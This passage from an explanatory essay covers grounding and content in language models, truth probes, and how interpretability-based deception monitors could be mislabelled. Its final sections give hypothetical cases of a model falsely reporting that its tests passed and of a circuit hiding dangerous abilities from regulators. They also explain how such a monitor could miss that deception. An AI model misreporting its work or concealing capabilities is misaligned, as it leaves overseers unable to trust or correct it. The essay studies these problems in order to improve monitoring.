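Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example of pre-training is the Othello network, which learned to track whose disc is on each square. This is good evidence that predicting text can produce more than a record of which words follow which. It is weaker evidence that such states are about anything beyond text, because the list of moves and the rules together determine the board. "The disc on E3 is mine" is a fact about the board but also a complicated fact about the list. The board can't change unless the list does, while Poland's capital could change even if every sentence about it stayed the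 same. The argument from pre-training works best for games, but games also make it hardest to tell whether a state is about the text or the world.

On this account, a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's states to be about the world. In the robot SayCan, for example, a language model breaks requests into simple steps that another system carries out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so the model's states gain no new functions. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer robot models, whose training depends on whether their actions succeed. They also ask which part has content in an agent that combines a language model with memory and tools. An agent that checked traffic cameras before sending a van over the Golden Gate Bridge might have a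 state that tracks the bridge today, even if no state of the language model alone did.

### Does a matching structure help?

In 2023, Anders Søgaard gave a different answer to the octopus thought experiment, arguing that patterns of word use reflect the structure of the world people talk about, and that this structure may be enough to work out what words refer to. Models trained separately on two languages often arrange their words so similarly that researchers can line up the arrangements and translate without a dictionary. If a model's arrangement of city names resembled a map closely enough, researchers could perhaps match the names to the cities in the same way.

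There is some evidence for such resemblances. Williams describes a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found a modest but statistically significant match between how three language models arrange colour words and how similar the colours look to people. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that activity along certain dimensions in language models varies with the dates of events and the locations of places.

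But two structures can match without one representing the other. Williams points out that a match with the world could be a coincidence, or a side effect of a match with text. Texts mention similar colours in similar contexts, so a model that captured only those contexts would also end up with something like a colour chart. The match with the world gives the states their content only if the model's processing responds to the relations between the states and its success depends on how well those relations match the world.

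A 2024 experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick bears on the first requirement. When a model answers a question about Poland's capital, certain layers add a vector that changes the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers added this same vector while the model was processing other countries. This tended to move the output towards the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The result suggests that later processing responds to at least some relations between vectors, but it doesn't show whether those relations stand for "capital of" or "word that goes with".

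Yida Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the second requirement in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two language models' activations, then altered the activations for a city so that the probes placed it nearer to or further from its true location. Moving it further away made the models significantly worse at naming the city's country, while moving it nearer helped only slightly. Williams argues that because neither model had been trained with human feedback, the researchers should have measured success by which words were likely rather than by which answers were true. Williams adds that they didn't test whether the models relied even more on a match with patterns in text.

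Williams proposes an experiment that would make this comparison. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs, and see which improved the model's performance more. They would measure performance by text prediction for a model with only pre-training, and by how many true answers it gave for a model trained on human feedback. If matching the real capitals helped more even for the model with only pre-training, that would be good evidence that it represents capitals as a step towards predicting words.

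A sceptic could still say that the layer matches a subtler pattern in text, such as which city people name when someone asks for a capital. That pattern fits the facts so closely that the experiment couldn't distinguish the two. To do that, we would need cases like Kraków, where the facts change before the text does. But a text-only model can't respond to such a change. If its states are about capitals rather than about what people call capitals, that must be because of how it acquired them.

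### Is the connection borrowed?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a language model is connected to the world only through the people who rate it. A frog goes hungry if its detector fires at pellets, whereas a language model's training selects for language that people find adequate, and only those people have direct contact with the facts.

But selection through someone else's judgement can't be the whole problem. A sniffer dog gets a treat when its handler thinks it has found explosives, and its brain may well come to represent explosives, or at least their smell. Unlike the model, the dog can smell the explosives for itself. So the objection is stronger when it rests on the model getting its information indirectly, through text, than when it rests on how the model is selected.

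Cojocariu also holds that a cat tracking a mouse is connected with the mouse without representing it, and that language can only coordinate with this kind of experience. If so, no test of a model's language could show that its states are about the world. But this view would also imply that a toad's neurons don't represent food or wormlike things, so anyone who thinks they represent one or the other has a reason to reject the argument.

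A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post asked how a language model differs from the controller in an ordinary machine, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has very simple contents, because they don't think content requires understanding or a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would help people rely on what they read from a model's internal states. For example, someone who wants to know whether a model is lying needs a state that tracks falsehood, whether or not the model understands anything.

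### When is a truth-tracking state a belief?

Researchers have tried to detect lies by comparing what a model outputs with what it "believes". Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes for this purpose, but as mentioned earlier, the probes did poorly on negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements like "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though some probes had been trained on other negated statements.

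Adding negations to the training data is easy, but many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts. A statement may also be easy to verify online, accepted by scientists, or believed by most people in the West. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | How a state could fail |
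|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about things the model should know | It classifies many common facts as false |
| Coherence | It treats logically related and reworded claims consistently | It classifies "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as both true |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
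| Use | The model relies on it, as on a belief, to choose its output | Reversing it changes nothing the model does |

Uniformity is like coherence, but applies across subjects rather than logical forms. It is partly a practical requirement, since researchers want to read a model's beliefs about questions whose answers they don't know. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. The direction that separated true statements from false ones differed even between positive and negative statements about cities.

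Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gives "even" a probability of 70% should give "odd" 30%. Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence is too weak to identify beliefs, partly because "most Westerners believe this" can also be coherent. A demanding test might rule out that alternative, because most people can believe each of two claims without most people believing both. If six people out of ten believe one claim and six believe the other, as few as two may believe both. But the difference would rarely show up on facts that nearly everyone knows.

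The use criterion helps more. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers reverse its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test. They altered a supposed truth direction and checked whether this changed the model's answer about whether a statement was true. This is useful evidence, but a state that affects how a model grades statements might not affect the advice it gives or the code it writes.

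It is also hard to predict how a belief should affect a model's output without knowing what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as well as an honest speaker. A model that successfully deceives someone may have perfectly accurate truth-tracking states, and only comparing those states with its output would reveal the deception.

### What a "deception" feature might miss

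Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, and deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Williams and colleagues note that a speaker can produce falsehoods without doing either, for instance by writing fiction, playing a role or making an honest mistake. A speaker can also deceive by leaving something out, without saying anything false. So a monitor that only compared a model's truth-tracking states with its outputs would wrongly flag fiction and miss misleading omissions.

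Suppose researchers instead find a feature that is active on passages about fraud, forged letters and confidence tricks, and label it "deception". Its content could simply be the topic. Or it could be that *the current speaker* is deceiving someone, which would be useful to track during pre-training because liars continue their sentences differently from honest people. What a monitor needs is a state that tracks whether *the model* is deceiving its user. These contents lead us to expect different activity in the following cases:

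| What the model does | "This text is about deception" | "The speaker is deceiving someone" | "The model is deceiving its user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarises a fraudster's memoir | Active | Silent | Silent |
| Writes lines for a lying character at the user's request | Depends on the scene | Active | Silent |
| Reports that all its software tests passed when it has registered that two failed | Silent | Active | Active |

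If the feature is about the topic, the monitor would flag the memoir and miss the false report, which may contain only ordinary technical language. The monitor could still do very well in development if the researchers' examples of deception were mostly stories *about* deception. If the feature is about the speaker, the monitor would catch the false report but also flag the play.

Suppressing the feature to fix the model could make matters worse. If the feature is about the topic, the model might stop mentioning fraud but continue to misreport its tests. Even if the feature tracks concealment by the model, suppressing it isn't always desirable. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides dangerous abilities from regulators, which developers would want to remove, and another that withholds public figures' home addresses, which they would want to keep.

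To test the label, researchers would have to separately vary the topic of the text, the honesty of the character speaking and the honesty of the model. They could then change the feature and check whether the model's reports match what it has registered about the test results more or less closely, not just whether it uses words like "trick" and "fraud". A feature that passed would be useful for monitoring the model even if philosophers still disagreed about whether the model intends or believes anything.
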